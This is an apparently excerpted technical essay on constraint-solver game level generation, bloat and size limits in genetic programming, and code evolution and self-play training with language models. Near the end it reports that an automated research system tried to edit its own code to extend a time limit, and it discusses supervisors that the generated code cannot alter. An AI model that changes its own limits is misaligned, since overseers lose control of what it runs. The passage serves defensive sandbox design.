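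## Game levels built by constraint solvers: what is guaranteed and what is not

A two-population search has to create many unplayable levels to reach playable ones. *Answer Set Programming for Procedural Content Generation* (Smith and Mateas, 2011) described generators that never complete an illegal level. The designer writes down what counts as a legal level, and a constraint solver returns only levels that fit this description. The leak rate is zero for every property the designer has described correctly, but the description may contain mistakes or leave out something the designer wanted.

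### Choose, deduce, forbid

In answer set programming, the programmer states facts and logical rules instead of a sequence of steps. Level generators written this way use choice rules to give the solver options, deductive rules to derive what follows from its choices, and integrity constraints to forbid certain results.

Suppose a level has 3 × 3 squares, with the start in the top left corner and the exit in the bottom right, and the player can move up, down, left or right. Given a list of the squares and their neighbours, four lines describe every level that has a path to the exit:

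```
{ wall(S) : other(S) }.
reached(S) :- start(S).
reached(T) :- reached(S), next(S,T), not wall(T).
:- exit(S), not reached(S).
```

The sign ":-" means "if". The first line lets the solver put a wall on any of the seven squares other than the start and exit, which allows 2⁷ = 128 levels. The next two lines define the squares the player can reach as the start and any open square next to a reachable one. The last line forbids levels in which the player can't reach the exit. That leaves 51 levels, and the solver can list them all.

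The solver makes a few choices at a time and checks what follows from them, so it doesn't have to build and test all 128 levels. If both squares next to the start are walls, the exit is out of reach whatever the other five squares contain, so the solver can reject all 32 of those levels together. Many solvers also record which combination of choices led to a dead end and avoid it later.

The solver doesn't make new levels by mutating old ones, so ruling out unplayable levels doesn't stop it from reaching playable ones. It could directly return the four-tile pit with a springboard, which a search that discarded unplayable levels could not reach in small steps.

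### Refraction: puzzles with a shortcut

Refraction is an online puzzle game that teaches fractions. Players place pieces on a 10 × 10 grid to direct laser beams from sources to targets. Each target needs a beam of a certain power, such as 3/4. Benders turn a beam, splitters divide it into equal parts, and combiners add beams whose fractions have the same denominator.

Smith, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *A Case Study of Expressively Constrainable Level Design Automation Tools*, generated each puzzle together with a solution, which proved that the puzzle was solvable. The designer could require this solution to involve particular sums. The team built its tools first with conventional algorithms and then again with answer set programming. On one complicated puzzle, the conventional program for finding solutions failed within an hour. The answer set program took 0.35 seconds to search,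 plus 0.34 seconds for grounding, which translates general rules into statements about the particular puzzle.

A puzzle that has the intended solution may also have others. *Quantifying over Play* (Smith, Butler and Popović, 2013) describes a level in which the designer wanted players to add 1/12 and 1/12 to make 2/12. Some players wrongly add denominators as well as numerators, and so believe that 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/12. To catch this mistake, the designer added two sources with a power of 1/6. The team noticed only much later that, because 1/6 equals 2/12, a player could connect just one of these sources to the target and solve the puzzle without adding anything.

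A person designed that level, but the generator had the same problem. It often added spare pieces to distract players, and these pieces let players solve the puzzle without using the concept it was meant to teach.

### Some solution and every solution

The earlier tools looked for a puzzle p and a solution s such that

∃ p, s: Form(p) ∧ Solves(s, p).

Form(p) means the puzzle is well formed. A program can quickly check a proposed answer by running the solution, so the problem is in NP.

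To exclude shortcuts, Smith and colleagues required that any solution t must use the concept:

∃ p, s ∀ t: Solves(s, p) ∧ [Solves(t, p) ⇒ Concept(t, p)].

The formula must still include the example solution s. Without it, an unsolvable puzzle would qualify, because a puzzle with no solutions has no solution that avoids the concept.

To prove that a puzzle has no shortcuts, the solver has to rule out every arrangement of pieces that solves it without the concept. There are about 860 billion ways to place six different pieces on an empty 10 × 10 board. This problem belongs to the class NP^NP, which computer scientists generally assume is much larger than NP. To check a proposed puzzle quickly, a computer would have to answer any NP question in a single step.

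An ordinary integrity constraint can't express the stronger requirement that every solution to a level have some property. In *ASP with applications to mazes and levels*, Nelson and Smith give the example of a dungeon in which the player finds a gem, carries it to an altar and then leaves. A designer might try to make each of these three stages involve some exploration by adding a constraint that rejects short walks. The solver would then produce an example player who wanders around, but a real player could still take a direct route. When Nelson and Smith instead required every solution to visit at least ten squares in each stage, the solver put rooms off the main path, although no rule mentioned rooms.

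Some requirements on every solution take much less computation to enforce. Smith and Mateas generated mazes of coloured squares in which the shortest solution had to take at least 22 steps. Deductive rules can work outward from the start to find the earliest step at which the player could reach the exit. If that step is late enough, no solution is too short. The search for shortcuts in Refraction is hard because no similarly quick calculation covers every arrangement of pieces.

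### How the solver looks for shortcuts

Smith and colleagues rejected the option of generating solvable puzzles and filtering out those with shortcuts, because the generator would keep proposing variations on the same flawed puzzle. If no puzzle could force players to use a concept, the generator would have to try every puzzle before it could report this.

The solver has two parts that share learned constraints. One part proposes a puzzle and a solution that uses the required concept. The other keeps the puzzle fixed and searches for a solution that doesn't use the concept. If it finds one, the first part gets a new constraint that excludes this puzzle and others that would fail for the same reason.

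The designer only has to mark which facts belong to the puzzle rather than the player's solution, and define what counts as using the concept. A seven-line program then compares sets of these facts. Let D be the set of facts that define the puzzle, including which pieces and properties it lacks, and let C be the fact that a solution uses the concept. The proposed solution has the set D ∪ {C}, while a shortcut, which solves the same puzzle without the concept, has only D. The solver rejects any proposal for which a legal alternative has a proper subset of the proposal's set, so it rejects every puzzle with a shortcut. A simpler puzzle with fewer pieces doesn't count as a smaller alternative, because D also records what the puzzle lacks.

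The team reported the time to the first puzzle for four requirements, on a laptop from 2011.

| What every solution had to do | Total time | Time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Use at least one splitter and one combiner | 7.3 s | 2.1 s |
| Use at least two of each | 18.9 s | 8.3 s |
| Join all the pieces in one network | 152 s | 140 s |
| Join them in one network, on a board with no obstacles | 74.2 s | 67.2 s |

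Each row describes one puzzle, so the table doesn't show how much the times vary or how often the solver would fail to finish. These times would be acceptable for preparing puzzles in advance, but most are too long to keep a player waiting.

Even this guarantee covers only the checked property. In the first puzzle in the table, players couldn't tell from the powers of the sources and targets that they needed to split or combine beams. They had to do so because of the directions in which the pieces emit them. Every solution used a splitter and a combiner, but a player might have found a solution by thinking about space instead of fractions. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that too many obstacles can cause a similar problem, because players may follow the remaining routes and get the mathematics right by accident. The team planned to define shortcuts using models of how players behave.

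### Matching patterns and reachable exits

Other generators give weaker guarantees. WaveFunctionCollapse, which Maxim Gumin released in 2016, collects the small patterns of tiles in an example, such as all its 3 × 3 patches, and fills a new grid using only those patterns. Each tile it places rules out some options nearby. The result looks like the example at close range, but it may have no path to the exit, because a wall across the whole level can consist entirely of patches from the example.

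The level generator in *Sturgeon* (Cooper, 2022) can enforce local patterns and also requires a path from the start to the goal. It represents each move as a link between two squares. For example, a jump counts only if there is solid ground under the starting point and open space along the arc. Cooper used the system for seven games with different ways of moving.

In *Literally Unplayable*, Cooper and Bazzaz required the solver to generate levels whose goal was unreachable. These levels resembled completable ones in their local patterns, so a designer can't infer that a level is playable from how closely it matches a playable example.

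A path to the goal doesn't guarantee that a level can be completed in games where the player can change the level. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, one wrong push can make a solution impossible. For games with more complicated rules, *Sturgeon-MKIII* (Cooper) describes each action as replacing some tiles with others, and generates the level together with a complete example of play.

A solver may also run out of time before it finds a level, so the guarantee applies only to the levels it returns. *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* (2025) uses Sturgeon, which generates levels that satisfy the stated constraints exactly, but it compares sets of patterns by how many attempts produce a level within a fixed time.

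### Repairing levels

A solver can also correct levels that another program made. In *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on 50 human-made levels for a simplified version of *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player has to find a key and reach a door. The network learned their style, but most of the levels it generated were unplayable.

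The team expressed the rules as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. To enforce paths, the program treats the player as a source of flow, with the key and the door each absorbing one unit. Flow can't pass through walls, so the equations have a solution only if the player can reach both. The solver searches for the playable level with the lowest total penalty for changes. Moving an object by one square adds 1 to the penalty and deleting it adds 10, so the solver tends to move an enemy out of the way instead of removing it.

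| Method | Playable | Duplicates | Playable and unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 24.3% | 46.9% | 12.9% |
| Neural network, then repair | 100% | 14.9% | 85.1% |
| Random tiles, then repair | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Each repair took 0.13 seconds on average. Discarding the network's unplayable levels would have left 129 usable levels out of 1,000, whereas repairing them gave 851. Repair can create duplicates. For example, two levels that differ only in which pieces of the outer wall are missing become identical when the solver fills the gaps. But 77% of the duplicates were already in the network's output.

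Repaired random levels did best on every measure in the table, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a benefit of using a network in another measure, the distance between the key and the door. Human designers tend to put the key far from the door, which makes the player explore. The shortest path between the two averaged 12.5 squares in the human levels, 8.6 in the repaired network levels and 7.8 in the repaired random ones, so the network closed only about a sixth of the gap between random and human levels.

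The rules for a "playable" level also don't ensure that a player could survive the walk to the key. They allow enemies to cover almost 60% of the available space.

A language model could replace the network. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes MarioGPT, a language model fine-tuned on 37 *Super Mario* levels with marked paths so that users could request features in words. A solver could repair its levels too. Alternatively, a language model could translate a designer's request into rules for a solver. The solver would then enforce any mistranslation in every level, but a person could check a page of rules more easily than thousands of levels.

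### When the model of the game is wrong

A solver guarantees that a level is playable in its model of the game, which may differ from the real game. For example, Cooper's rules for one platform game leave out velocity. If a jump in the real game requires a run-up and the model omits this, the solver may put a wide gap next to a wall, where the player has no room to run. Checking the level again with the same model won't reveal the mistake, but having a program play it in the real game might.

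In *Spacetime Constraints for Continuous Gameplay*, Vandara and Cooper (2026) tried to model movement more closely by dividing time into small steps and constraining how position, speed and collisions change from one step to the next. The solver had to find both the block layout and the player's button presses. In some places, its paths slipped through or around parts of the level. Vandara and Cooper suspect that the length of the time steps and the solver's precise control caused this.

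Such a slip is possible if the model checks for collisions only at the end of each step. Suppose a character one unit wide starts just to the left of a wall one unit thick and moves three units to the right per step. After one step, it is entirely to the right of the wall. The model permits the move because the character doesn't overlap the wall when the model checks.

Vandara and Cooper also showed that the same constraints can run the game itself, so the model and the game match exactly. But the game then has the same faults as the model. For example, a level might be solvable only by slipping through a wall with timing that no human could manage.

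If designers can't make the model exact, they can choose which way it errs. Underestimating what players can do is safer for guaranteeing that a level has a solution. A model that limits jumps to three tiles when players can jump four will exclude some good levels, but it won't accept a gap that is too wide. Overestimating is safer for guaranteeing that there are no shortcuts, because a solver can't find a shortcut that depends on a move missing from its model. A designer who wants both guarantees could use an underestimate for the example solution and an overestimate for the shortcut search.

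### Any legal level or the most extreme one

The share of levels that such an error makes impossible depends on how the designer chooses among the legal levels. Suppose each level has one gap, a whole number of units wide, from 1 to 20. The model allows all 20 widths, but the player in the actual game can jump at most 19 units. If the solver picks a width at random, 5% of its levels are impossible. If the designer asks for a gap of at least 10 units, one of the 11 remaining widths is impossible, or about 9%. If the designer asks for the widest legal gap, every level has a 20-unit gap and is impossible.

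This is simple arithmetic, not an experiment, and it assumes that errors are more common among the levels the designer favors. That is likely when the designer wants difficult levels, because impossible levels that are mistaken for possible ones tend to be among those that look hardest. An open-ended search that used a solver to generate levels and kept the hardest would also select for these errors, even if the solver itself only looked for legal levels.

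Smith and Mateas recommend generating levels that are good enough rather than the best, because they wanted a large variety. In this example, doing so also keeps most of the levels away from the edge of the model, where the model is faulty.

Asking a solver for any legal level doesn't produce a random sample, however. Smith, Andersen and colleagues found that their solver often crowded all the pieces into one corner of the board when it used a fast, simple search strategy. These layouts were legal, and changing the strategy or adding randomness didn't reliably prevent them. The team had to add a constraint that required an active piece in every half of the board. Even without an instruction to optimize, a solver may therefore keep returning the same odd kind of level because it finds that kind first.

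### Solving time, repetition and what logic can't express

Solving times vary widely between problems. Zhang and colleagues needed a fraction of a second per level, while Vandara and Cooper needed 198 seconds on average for a small level with at most five blocks and two hazards. Their solver took 772 seconds to find a path through a human-designed level. Grounding can add to the time. *SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2014) reports that grounding took from almost no time to hundreds of seconds in level generation, though a generator can often reuse the result.

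Solvers don't automatically avoid repeating levels. *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus* (2025) used Sturgeon to generate a large set of levels without guaranteeing that each was unique, although a preliminary check found no major problem with duplicates. A designer can forbid exact copies, but the solver may then produce levels that differ by only one unimportant tile.

Answer set programming also requires a finite set of possibilities, so the designer has to limit the size of each level. The 3 × 3 grid can't produce anything new after its 51 legal levels. A 10 × 10 grid in which each square either has a wall or is empty has about 10³⁰ arrangements, which is too many to exhaust, but a search over them can only produce arrangements of walls. Any bound on the representation limits an open-ended search in the same way.

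Some properties are impractical to express in logical rules. Smith and Mateas give fun, beauty and the results of running an arbitrary program as examples. They suggest listing specific failures instead. A designer may not be able to define how difficult a maze is, but can describe several ways a maze can be too easy, and add more after looking at the solver's output.

This resembles the series of patches in Arbital's story about the AI that tries to make people happy. Patching is less risky for game levels, because the designer can look at the results before anyone plays them. Also, nothing pushes a solver that accepts any legal level toward the ones just outside a ban, though a solver that maximizes a score may well favor them.

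Harm is at least as hard to define as fun, and no short list of logical rules can identify every written task that teaches someone to do something dangerous. For properties the rules can't express, Smith and Mateas suggest putting the solver inside a larger system that generates candidates and tests them. The solver would still guarantee the properties that the rules describe, but a harm test in the outer system would let some harmful tasks through, like any other filter.

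## Genetic programming: size limits and the growth of useless code

Answer set programming requires the designer to fix the size of a level. A search that evolves computer programs has no built-in size limit, and its programs tend to get longer whether or not they get better. Builders usually cap program size. If size is counted correctly, the cap excludes every oversized program, but it also changes which programs the search produces below the limit.

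Genetic programming usually represents a program as a tree. The expression x × x + 1 has five nodes: a plus sign at the root, a multiplication sign and the number 1 below it, and two x's below the multiplication sign. Its depth is 2, the number of steps from the root to the farthest node. The search starts with a population of small random trees, runs each one, and gives it a fitness score for how well it does its task. Fitter programs are more likely to become parents. New programs come mainly from crossover, which replaces a random branch in a copy of one parent with a random branch from another. If the branch x × x replaces the 1 in the example, the offspring is x × x + x × x, which has seven nodes.

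In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that the average size of these programs hardly changed for some generations and then rose quickly, typically without a matching rise in fitness. They call such growth bloat. A population that starts with tiny programs may need larger ones to solve its problem, so not all growth is bloat. Bloated programs take longer to run, are hard for people to understand, and may do badly on data that the search has not used.

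### Three explanations

The first explanation is protection against damaging crossover. Suppose that x × x + 1 is the ideal program. The longer program

x × x + 1 + (x − x) × T

gives the same output whatever expression T stands for, because x − x is zero. It has ten nodes plus those in T. If T has 90 nodes and crossover cuts at a random node, 90% of the cuts fall inside T and do no harm, whereas almost any cut to the five-node version spoils it. The two programs are equally fit, but the offspring of the long one are more likely to be as good as their parent. A variant of this explanation adds that useless branches tend to be small, because they sit low in the tree. When crossover removes one, the branch that replaces it is larger on average, so the undamaged offspring tend to be larger than their parents.

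The second explanation is that there are more long programs than short ones at a given fitness. *The Effects of Size and Depth Limits on Tree Based Genetic Programming* (Crane and McPhee, 2006) uses a test problem in which fit programs are easy to count. Each node has either two branches or none, and a tree is fit only if its root is labelled 1 and every other node is labelled 0. Every tree shape with more than one node can therefore be labelled correctly in exactly one way. There are two such shapes with five nodes, 16,796 with 21 nodes and about 6.6 billion with 41. A search that finds fit trees more or less at random will therefore mostly find large ones.

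The third explanation is that crossover produces many very short programs and selection removes them, which raises the average size. For example, two parents might each have five nodes, three of which are end points. Crossover cuts the first parent at its root one time in five and picks a single end point from the second parent three times in five, so the offspring is a single node 12% of the time. Equally often, the whole second tree replaces an end point of the first, which gives nine nodes. The average stays at five, but the sizes spread out, and over many generations very short programs become the most common kind. Selection discards them because most problems have no very short solution. The remaining programs are longer than average, and crossover then spreads the sizes out again.

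### The size equation

These explanations all have to fit a simple equation. Suppose that crossover leaves the average size unchanged, as it does when it treats the two parents alike. The expected mean size of the next generation then equals the mean size of the parents that selection picks. If a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness f, and its size is s, the expected mean size is

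(sum of s × f) / (sum of f).

Subtracting the current mean size gives

change in mean size = Cov(s, f) / mean fitness,

where Cov, the covariance, is positive when larger programs tend to be fitter. Suppose that a population has three programs with 10, 20 and 30 nodes and fitnesses of 2, 3 and 3. The mean size is 20 and the mean fitness is 8/3. The covariance is 10/3, so the mean size is expected to rise by 1.25, to 21.25. The 30-node program is no better than the 20-node one. The mean rises because the smallest program is worse than both.

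This is a special case of Price's theorem, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. In *Price's Theorem and the MAX Problem*, Langdon and Poli report experimental evidence that the theorem applies to genetic programming.

The equation implies that with this kind of crossover, programs grow only if selection favours the larger ones. Dignum and Poli (2008), in *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*, ran populations in which every program had the same fitness, so selection could not favour larger programs. In runs with trees like those above, the mean size went from 15.0 nodes to 14.5 in 500 generations. In three more sets of runs with other kinds of node, it changed by at most 7%. On its own, the second explanation would seem to predict growth here, since all programs were equally fit and most possible programs are long. The large number of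 long programs is therefore not enough to cause bloat, at least with this crossover.

Crane and McPhee's problem supports the first explanation. The offspring of two fit trees is fit if crossover cuts both at the root or neither. For parents with a and b nodes, the chance of this is

1/(ab) + (1 − 1/a)(1 − 1/b).

The runs began with trees of seven nodes. Two parents of that size produce a fit offspring 76% of the time, compared with 95% for two parents of 41 nodes. All fit trees score the same, so this reliability is a larger parent's only advantage, yet the trees in the populations still grew quickly. Crane and McPhee also thought that accurate copying was the likely cause of the growth.

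Dignum and Poli tested the third explanation by preventing programs from becoming parents once they had appeared a certain number of times. Short programs recur most often because there are few of them, so this rule mainly excluded them. In populations where fitness was otherwise equal, average program size increased, even when the rule allowed 200 appearances. The opposite rule, which penalized programs that had not appeared before, greatly reduced growth on a problem in which a program steers an artificial ant towards food. These experiments show that excluding short programs is enough to increase average program size, but not how much of the growth in an ordinary run happens for this reason.

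Poli, McPhee and Vanneschi (2008), in *The impact of population size on code growth in GP*, identify two weaknesses in the third explanation, which assumes a population large enough to contain programs of every relevant size and doesn't specify what makes short programs unfit. The first and third explanations can both be true, since each describes a way for larger programs to leave more surviving descendants.

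### A penalty that keeps the mean size constant

The oldest alternative to a cap is parsimony pressure, which subtracts c × s from each program's fitness before selection. The builder has to choose c, and the result is sensitive to the choice, as the three-program example shows.

| Penalty per node, c | Adjusted fitness of the programs with 10, 20 and 30 nodes | Expected mean size of the next generation |
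|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3, 3 | 21.25 |
| 0.02 | 1.8, 2.6, 2.4 | 20.9 |
| 0.05 | 1.5, 2, 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1, 1, 0 | 15 |

If c is too small, the programs still grow. If it is too large, the search mainly looks for small programs and may end with tiny ones that do nothing useful. The right value differs between problems and changes during a run.

Riccardo Poli and Nicholas McPhee derived the value that keeps the mean constant. The size equation also holds for the adjusted fitness, so the mean stays put if the covariance between size and adjusted fitness is zero. That covariance is

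Cov(s, f − cs) = Cov(s, f) − c × Var(s),

where Var(s) is the variance of the sizes. It is zero when

c = Cov(s, f) / Var(s).

In the example, the variance is 200/3, so c is (10/3) / (200/3) = 0.05, which is the value in the third row of the table. With this value, the program with 30 nodes has the same chance of becoming a parent as the one with 10, although its original fitness is higher.

The search recalculates c in every generation. Poli and McPhee showed how closely this controls mean program size by making the mean follow arbitrary curves on a standard test problem. In one set of runs, the target rose and fell in a wave between 100 and 200 nodes, and in another it rose by one node per generation.

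The method controls only the mean program size, so a single program can still be very large if its fitness is high enough. It also penalizes useful and useless code alike. If a problem needs larger programs, the larger ones will be fitter, c will rise, and the penalty will cancel their advantage. A builder who expects this can let the target size grow.

Another approach is to change crossover. In *Size Fair and Homologous Tree Genetic Programming Crossovers*, Langdon found that trees became about one level deeper per generation with ordinary crossover. Size-fair crossover first chooses the branch to remove and then limits the size of its replacement. Programs grew considerably less, and Langdon found no loss of performance. Ordinary crossover already leaves the mean size unchanged, but the size equation suggests that size-fair crossover reduces growth by narrowing the spread of sizes, which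 gives selection less opportunity to favour large programs.

### Depth limits

John Koza, whose 1992 and 1994 books did much to establish genetic programming, limited the depth of his trees to 17. He did not consider this a significant restriction, because a tree of that depth could contain 131,072 nodes. Crane and McPhee count depth slightly differently, which makes the maximum 262,143 nodes.

They tested limits on their labelling problem by giving a fitness of zero to any tree that exceeded the limit. They ran about 30 populations for 3,000 generations at each limit, with depth limits from 5 to 50 and size limits from 50 to 15,000 nodes. The average size rose quickly and then levelled off. With Koza's depth limit of 17, it levelled off at about 42 nodes, and the largest of nearly 100 million trees had 341. Koza's limit therefore restricted the search far more than the largest tree it allows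 in theory would suggest, at least on this problem.

The reason is that crossover tends to produce stringy trees with a few long branches, which reach the depth limit while they are still small. A tree reaches the maximum size for its depth only if every branch splits at every level. A size limit of 118 nodes kept the average tree size about the same as a depth limit of 17 did, and a size limit of 600 nodes matched a depth limit of 50.

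In one run with a depth limit of 23, the trees averaged about 50,000 nodes, and some had more than 3.7 million, while the other runs with this limit levelled off at about 70. The run took about eight hours instead of five minutes. Crane and McPhee first suspected a programming error but found none. By chance, the early population had filled with bushy trees, whose offspring were also bushy and could keep growing without getting deeper. The researchers needed to limit size, and limiting depth had done that in hundreds of other runs, but these trees grew very large while staying within the depth limit.

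This happened once in more than 300 runs, so a builder who tested a depth limit in a few dozen runs would probably conclude that it also limits size. If the chance is 1 in 300 per run, 30 trial runs have a 90% chance of missing it. Crane and McPhee recommend limiting size directly.

A size limit does not directly limit depth. Under the limit of 118 nodes, more trees were deeper than 17 levels, some of them much deeper. This matters if, for example, each level adds a delay when the program runs.

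### How a cap changes the search below it

Some implementations replace an oversized offspring with a copy of one of its parents. Suppose that the limit is 100 nodes and that crossover damages half of the offspring it produces. If a parent with 50 nodes never produces offspring over the limit, 50 of its 100 offspring are undamaged. If a parent with 95 nodes produces oversized offspring 40% of the time, 40 of its 100 offspring are replaced with copies of the parent and half of the other 60 are undamaged, for a total of 70. The replacement rule therefore favors programs just under the limit, and the population fills up with them.

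Giving oversized offspring a fitness of zero, as Crane and McPhee did, removes this advantage. So does rejecting the offspring and retrying crossover with different cuts or new parents. All these versions define an acceptable program the same way and have a leak rate of zero. They differ only in what the search does after a rejection.

Dignum and Poli found that size limits can also make programs grow faster at first. They evolved programs to determine whether an even number of four inputs were switched on, with limits of 75, 100, 125 and 150 nodes or none at all, and averaged 100 runs of each. For the first 10 to 15 generations, the most common program size, which they tracked instead of the mean, rose faster with a limit than without one, and the tighter limits had the stronger effect.

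The example of the two five-node parents helps explain this. A limit of eight nodes removes the nine-node offspring but keeps the single-node ones. The share of single-node offspring rises from 12% to nearly 14%, and the average size falls from 5 to about 4.5. When all programs had equal fitness, length limits did make short programs more common. If these short programs can't solve the problem, selection discards them, and longer programs supply a larger share of the parents.

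Dignum and Poli conclude that size limits almost completely defeat their purpose early in a run, and they suggest applying a limit only once the average program size passes a threshold. However, the limit speeds up growth only temporarily, and no program ever exceeds it. A builder who wants to keep a run from exhausting the computer's memory can therefore accept the faster early growth, but one who wants short programs has more reason to delay the limit.

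A cap can also exclude stepping stones to better solutions. In the MAX problem, the search has to build the tree with the largest value from plus signs, multiplication signs and the number 0.5, within a fixed depth. With a limit of four levels, adding pairs of 0.5 gives 1, adding pairs of 1 gives 2, adding pairs of 2 gives 4, and multiplying 4 by 4 gives the maximum of 16. But suppose that every tree in the population has a plus sign at its root, and the best ones have a value of 4 + 4 = 8.

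Crossover can only put a multiplication sign at the root by moving one up from lower in the tree. The branch that moves up has at most three levels, so its value is at most 4, half the current best, and selection will probably discard it before it can grow back to four levels. Without the limit, crossover could improve the tree more easily. If one of the 4s is 2 × 2, replacing one of those 2s with a 4 gives 4 × 2 + 4 = 12. The new tree is better than its parent, but it has five levels, one more than the limit allows.

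Langdon and Poli confirmed that crossover and a depth limit can together trap a population at a suboptimal solution, even when the population remains varied. In many cases the limit only slowed the search, and the population could still reach the best solution if the run continued long enough.

A cap can also be so tight that no solution fits under it. One rule of thumb is to estimate the size of the smallest solution and add 50% to 200%. For a solution of 20 nodes, the limit would be between 30 and 60. But the builder rarely knows the size of the smallest solution before the search finds one, so setting a limit usually takes some trial and error.

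### Combining a cap with a penalty

In *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming*, Luke and Panait (2006) combined a depth limit with each of nine other methods and tested the combinations on four problems. They found that combining a depth limit with a size penalty was generally more effective than using either alone.

A size penalty affects the typical program throughout the run, but it sets no maximum, so it can't guarantee that a program will fit in memory. A cap does set a maximum but puts no pressure on programs below it. McPhee, Jarvis and Crane found in *On the Strength of Size Limits in Linear Genetic Programming* that the average size fluctuates within wide bounds when the limit is loose. A builder who uses both can set the cap well above the size that a solution is likely to need, because the penalty is mainly what keeps programs short.

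### Growth in what the cap does not count

A limit on the number of nodes doesn't limit running time or memory. Suppose a language has an instruction that repeats the branch below it ten times. Each copy adds one node and multiplies the running time by ten, so nesting nine of them above a single step makes a ten-node program that takes a billion steps. In Talakat, short level scripts similarly created millions of spawners. Every number also counts as one node, whether it has one digit or a thousand, so a program can store a long table of answers in a single number.

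Useless code can therefore shift into a form that the limit doesn't count. It will do so if that form gives programs the same advantage, such as protection from crossover, or if nothing selects against it. Some researchers limit evaluation time instead of size, which also accounts for loops and slow operations. But processor time doesn't include time spent sleeping, so GenProg's sleeping programs stayed within a limit on it by using none. A builder who needs a program to finish has to limit elapsed time, and may need separate limits on memory, disk space and the number of processes the program starts.

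Each of these limits sets an exact bound on one quantity, and together they bound what a program can use, which is often all the builder needs. They don't ensure that the program is simple or that it will work on new data. Researchers have found that controlling size does not always prevent overfitting, in which a program does well on the examples it evolved with and badly on others.

### Code that language models write

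In newer systems, a language model replaces crossover. The system shows the model one or more existing programs with their scores and prompts it for a better one, then runs the result and keeps or discards it. The model reads the whole program instead of cutting it at a random point, so useless code probably does less to protect it. But the model may still add more code than it removes, in which case programs will grow even when selection does not favour long ones.

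The evidence so far indicates that programs written by language models do grow. Van Stein and Kotthoff (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, analysed the programs that language models produced on three classes of benchmark problems. The code tended to become more complex with repeated prompting. The added complexity worsened performance only in some cases, so part of the growth may have been useful. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) uses a language model to design the rule that selects parents in a genetic programming system. The code for this rule also became too long and intricate, which the paper compares to bloat and links to stagnating performance. The paper reports that controlling bloat made the code easier to interpret and the search more effective.

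Both results show that growth can occur in these systems, but they don't establish its cause. A model might add code because it is asked for an improvement each time, and adding a special case is easier than redesigning the program. Training might also have biased it toward elaborate code. Running such a system with random selection would help separate the causes, as Dignum and Poli's runs with equal fitness did for crossover. Any steady growth that remained would come from the model.

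If the model does add code, the penalty from the size equation has to be larger. Suppose that in the three-program example the model's changes add one node on average. Selection then has to reduce the mean from 20 to 19 to compensate. This requires

(170 − 1,400c) / (8 − 60c) = 19,

which gives c ≈ 0.07 instead of 0.05. The builder can estimate the average addition by comparing each new program with its parent, before any selection takes place.

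The unit of the cap also matters. A model can meet a limit on lines by putting more on each line, so a limit on tokens or on nodes in the parsed program is harder to get around. Long programs take extra compute here, because the system usually includes the parents in its next request and the model has to process them again.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined complete records of searches driven by language models and found a related inefficiency. On mathematical tasks, automatically tuning the numerical settings of a single intermediate program often produced a result as good as or better than the best program of the whole run. Most of each run's budget also went to branches that contributed nothing to the final result. The tuning result suggests that some of the later rewriting achieved little that tuning could not have, so a builder could limit the number of rewrites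 and tune the best program afterwards. It is not evidence of bloat, however, because adjusting a number doesn't make a program longer.

### Limits that the generated program can reach

An evolved expression tree can't change its own size limit, because a separate program counts its nodes. A language model that writes and runs ordinary code may have access to the files that contain its limits. In 2024, the developers of an automated research system reported that when its experiments hit a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

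This differs from the sleeping programs, which left GenProg's limit in force. A better measurement would have caught them, but no measurement helps if the generated code can change the threshold or switch off the timer. The limit has to be somewhere the generator cannot write. For a time limit, a separate supervising program can start the candidate, keep its own clock and stop the candidate when the time is up. The candidate must not have permission to change the supervisor or its settings, or to start processes that keep running after the candidate is stopped.

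## Absolute Zero and after: running generated tasks before training on them

A program that supervises generated code can record what the code returns, as well as stop it when its time is up. The recorded result can then serve as the answer to a practice question. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this to train a language model without human-made questions or answers. The model writes short Python programs, a Python interpreter runs them, and the same model then answers questions about them. Researchers call this self-play, because the learner supplies its own exercises or opponents.

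Each task combines a program, an input and an output, and the solver sees only some of these. Suppose the program adds up the even numbers in a list. In one kind of task, the solver gets the list [1, 2, 4] and has to predict the output, 6. In another, it gets the output and has to find a list that produces it. The list [6] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 4], because the interpreter checks the answer by running the program on it. In the third kind, the solver gets several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. The interpreter tests this program on inputs the solver has not seen.

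When the model acts as the proposer, it sees six earlier tasks and a request for something different. Its reward depends on how well the solver does in eight attempts. If the share of correct answers is r, the reward is 0 when r is 0 or 1, and 1 − r otherwise. For a task that the solver gets right with probability p, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸,

which peaks at about 0.65 when p is 26%. The measure p(1 − p), which Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues used to choose levels, peaks at 50%, so Absolute Zero's reward favours harder tasks.

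Like p(1 − p), the proposer's reward is high for tasks that depend only on chance. If a program returns one of four values at random and the solver guesses evenly among them, the solver matches the recorded answer 25% of the time, and the proposer gets almost the highest average reward possible. The system therefore needs a separate check for such tasks.

### Three checks before a task enters the pool

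Absolute Zero's gate applies three checks to each proposed program and input:

1. The program runs without an error and returns something.
2. It uses no package on a list of forbidden ones.
3. It returns the same output when the interpreter runs it again.

Some of the forbidden packages start other processes, which could harm the computer. Others supply random numbers, dates or times, which would make the output vary. Another, hashlib, is presumably forbidden because it turns data into codes that no solver could reverse in practice to find the input. The paper describes the ban after it describes the first run, but the ban can protect the computer only if the system checks for forbidden packages before it runs anything.

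The ban covers only the names on the list, which doesn't include Python's built-in function for opening files. A program can use that function to overwrite a file without importing a package. Zhao and colleagues recommend running the code on a separate service for better safety.

When a program fails a check, Absolute Zero keeps it out of the pool and gives the proposer a reward of −1. A program that passes enters the pool even if the solver always or never gets it right. Difficulty affects the proposer's reward but not admission, whereas POET's filter rejected courses that were too easy or too hard.

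### What repeated runs can detect

If a program returns value i with probability pᵢ, the chance that k independent runs all agree is the sum of pᵢᵏ over all its values. For a program that returns either of two values with equal chance, this is

2 × (1/2)ᵏ = 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.
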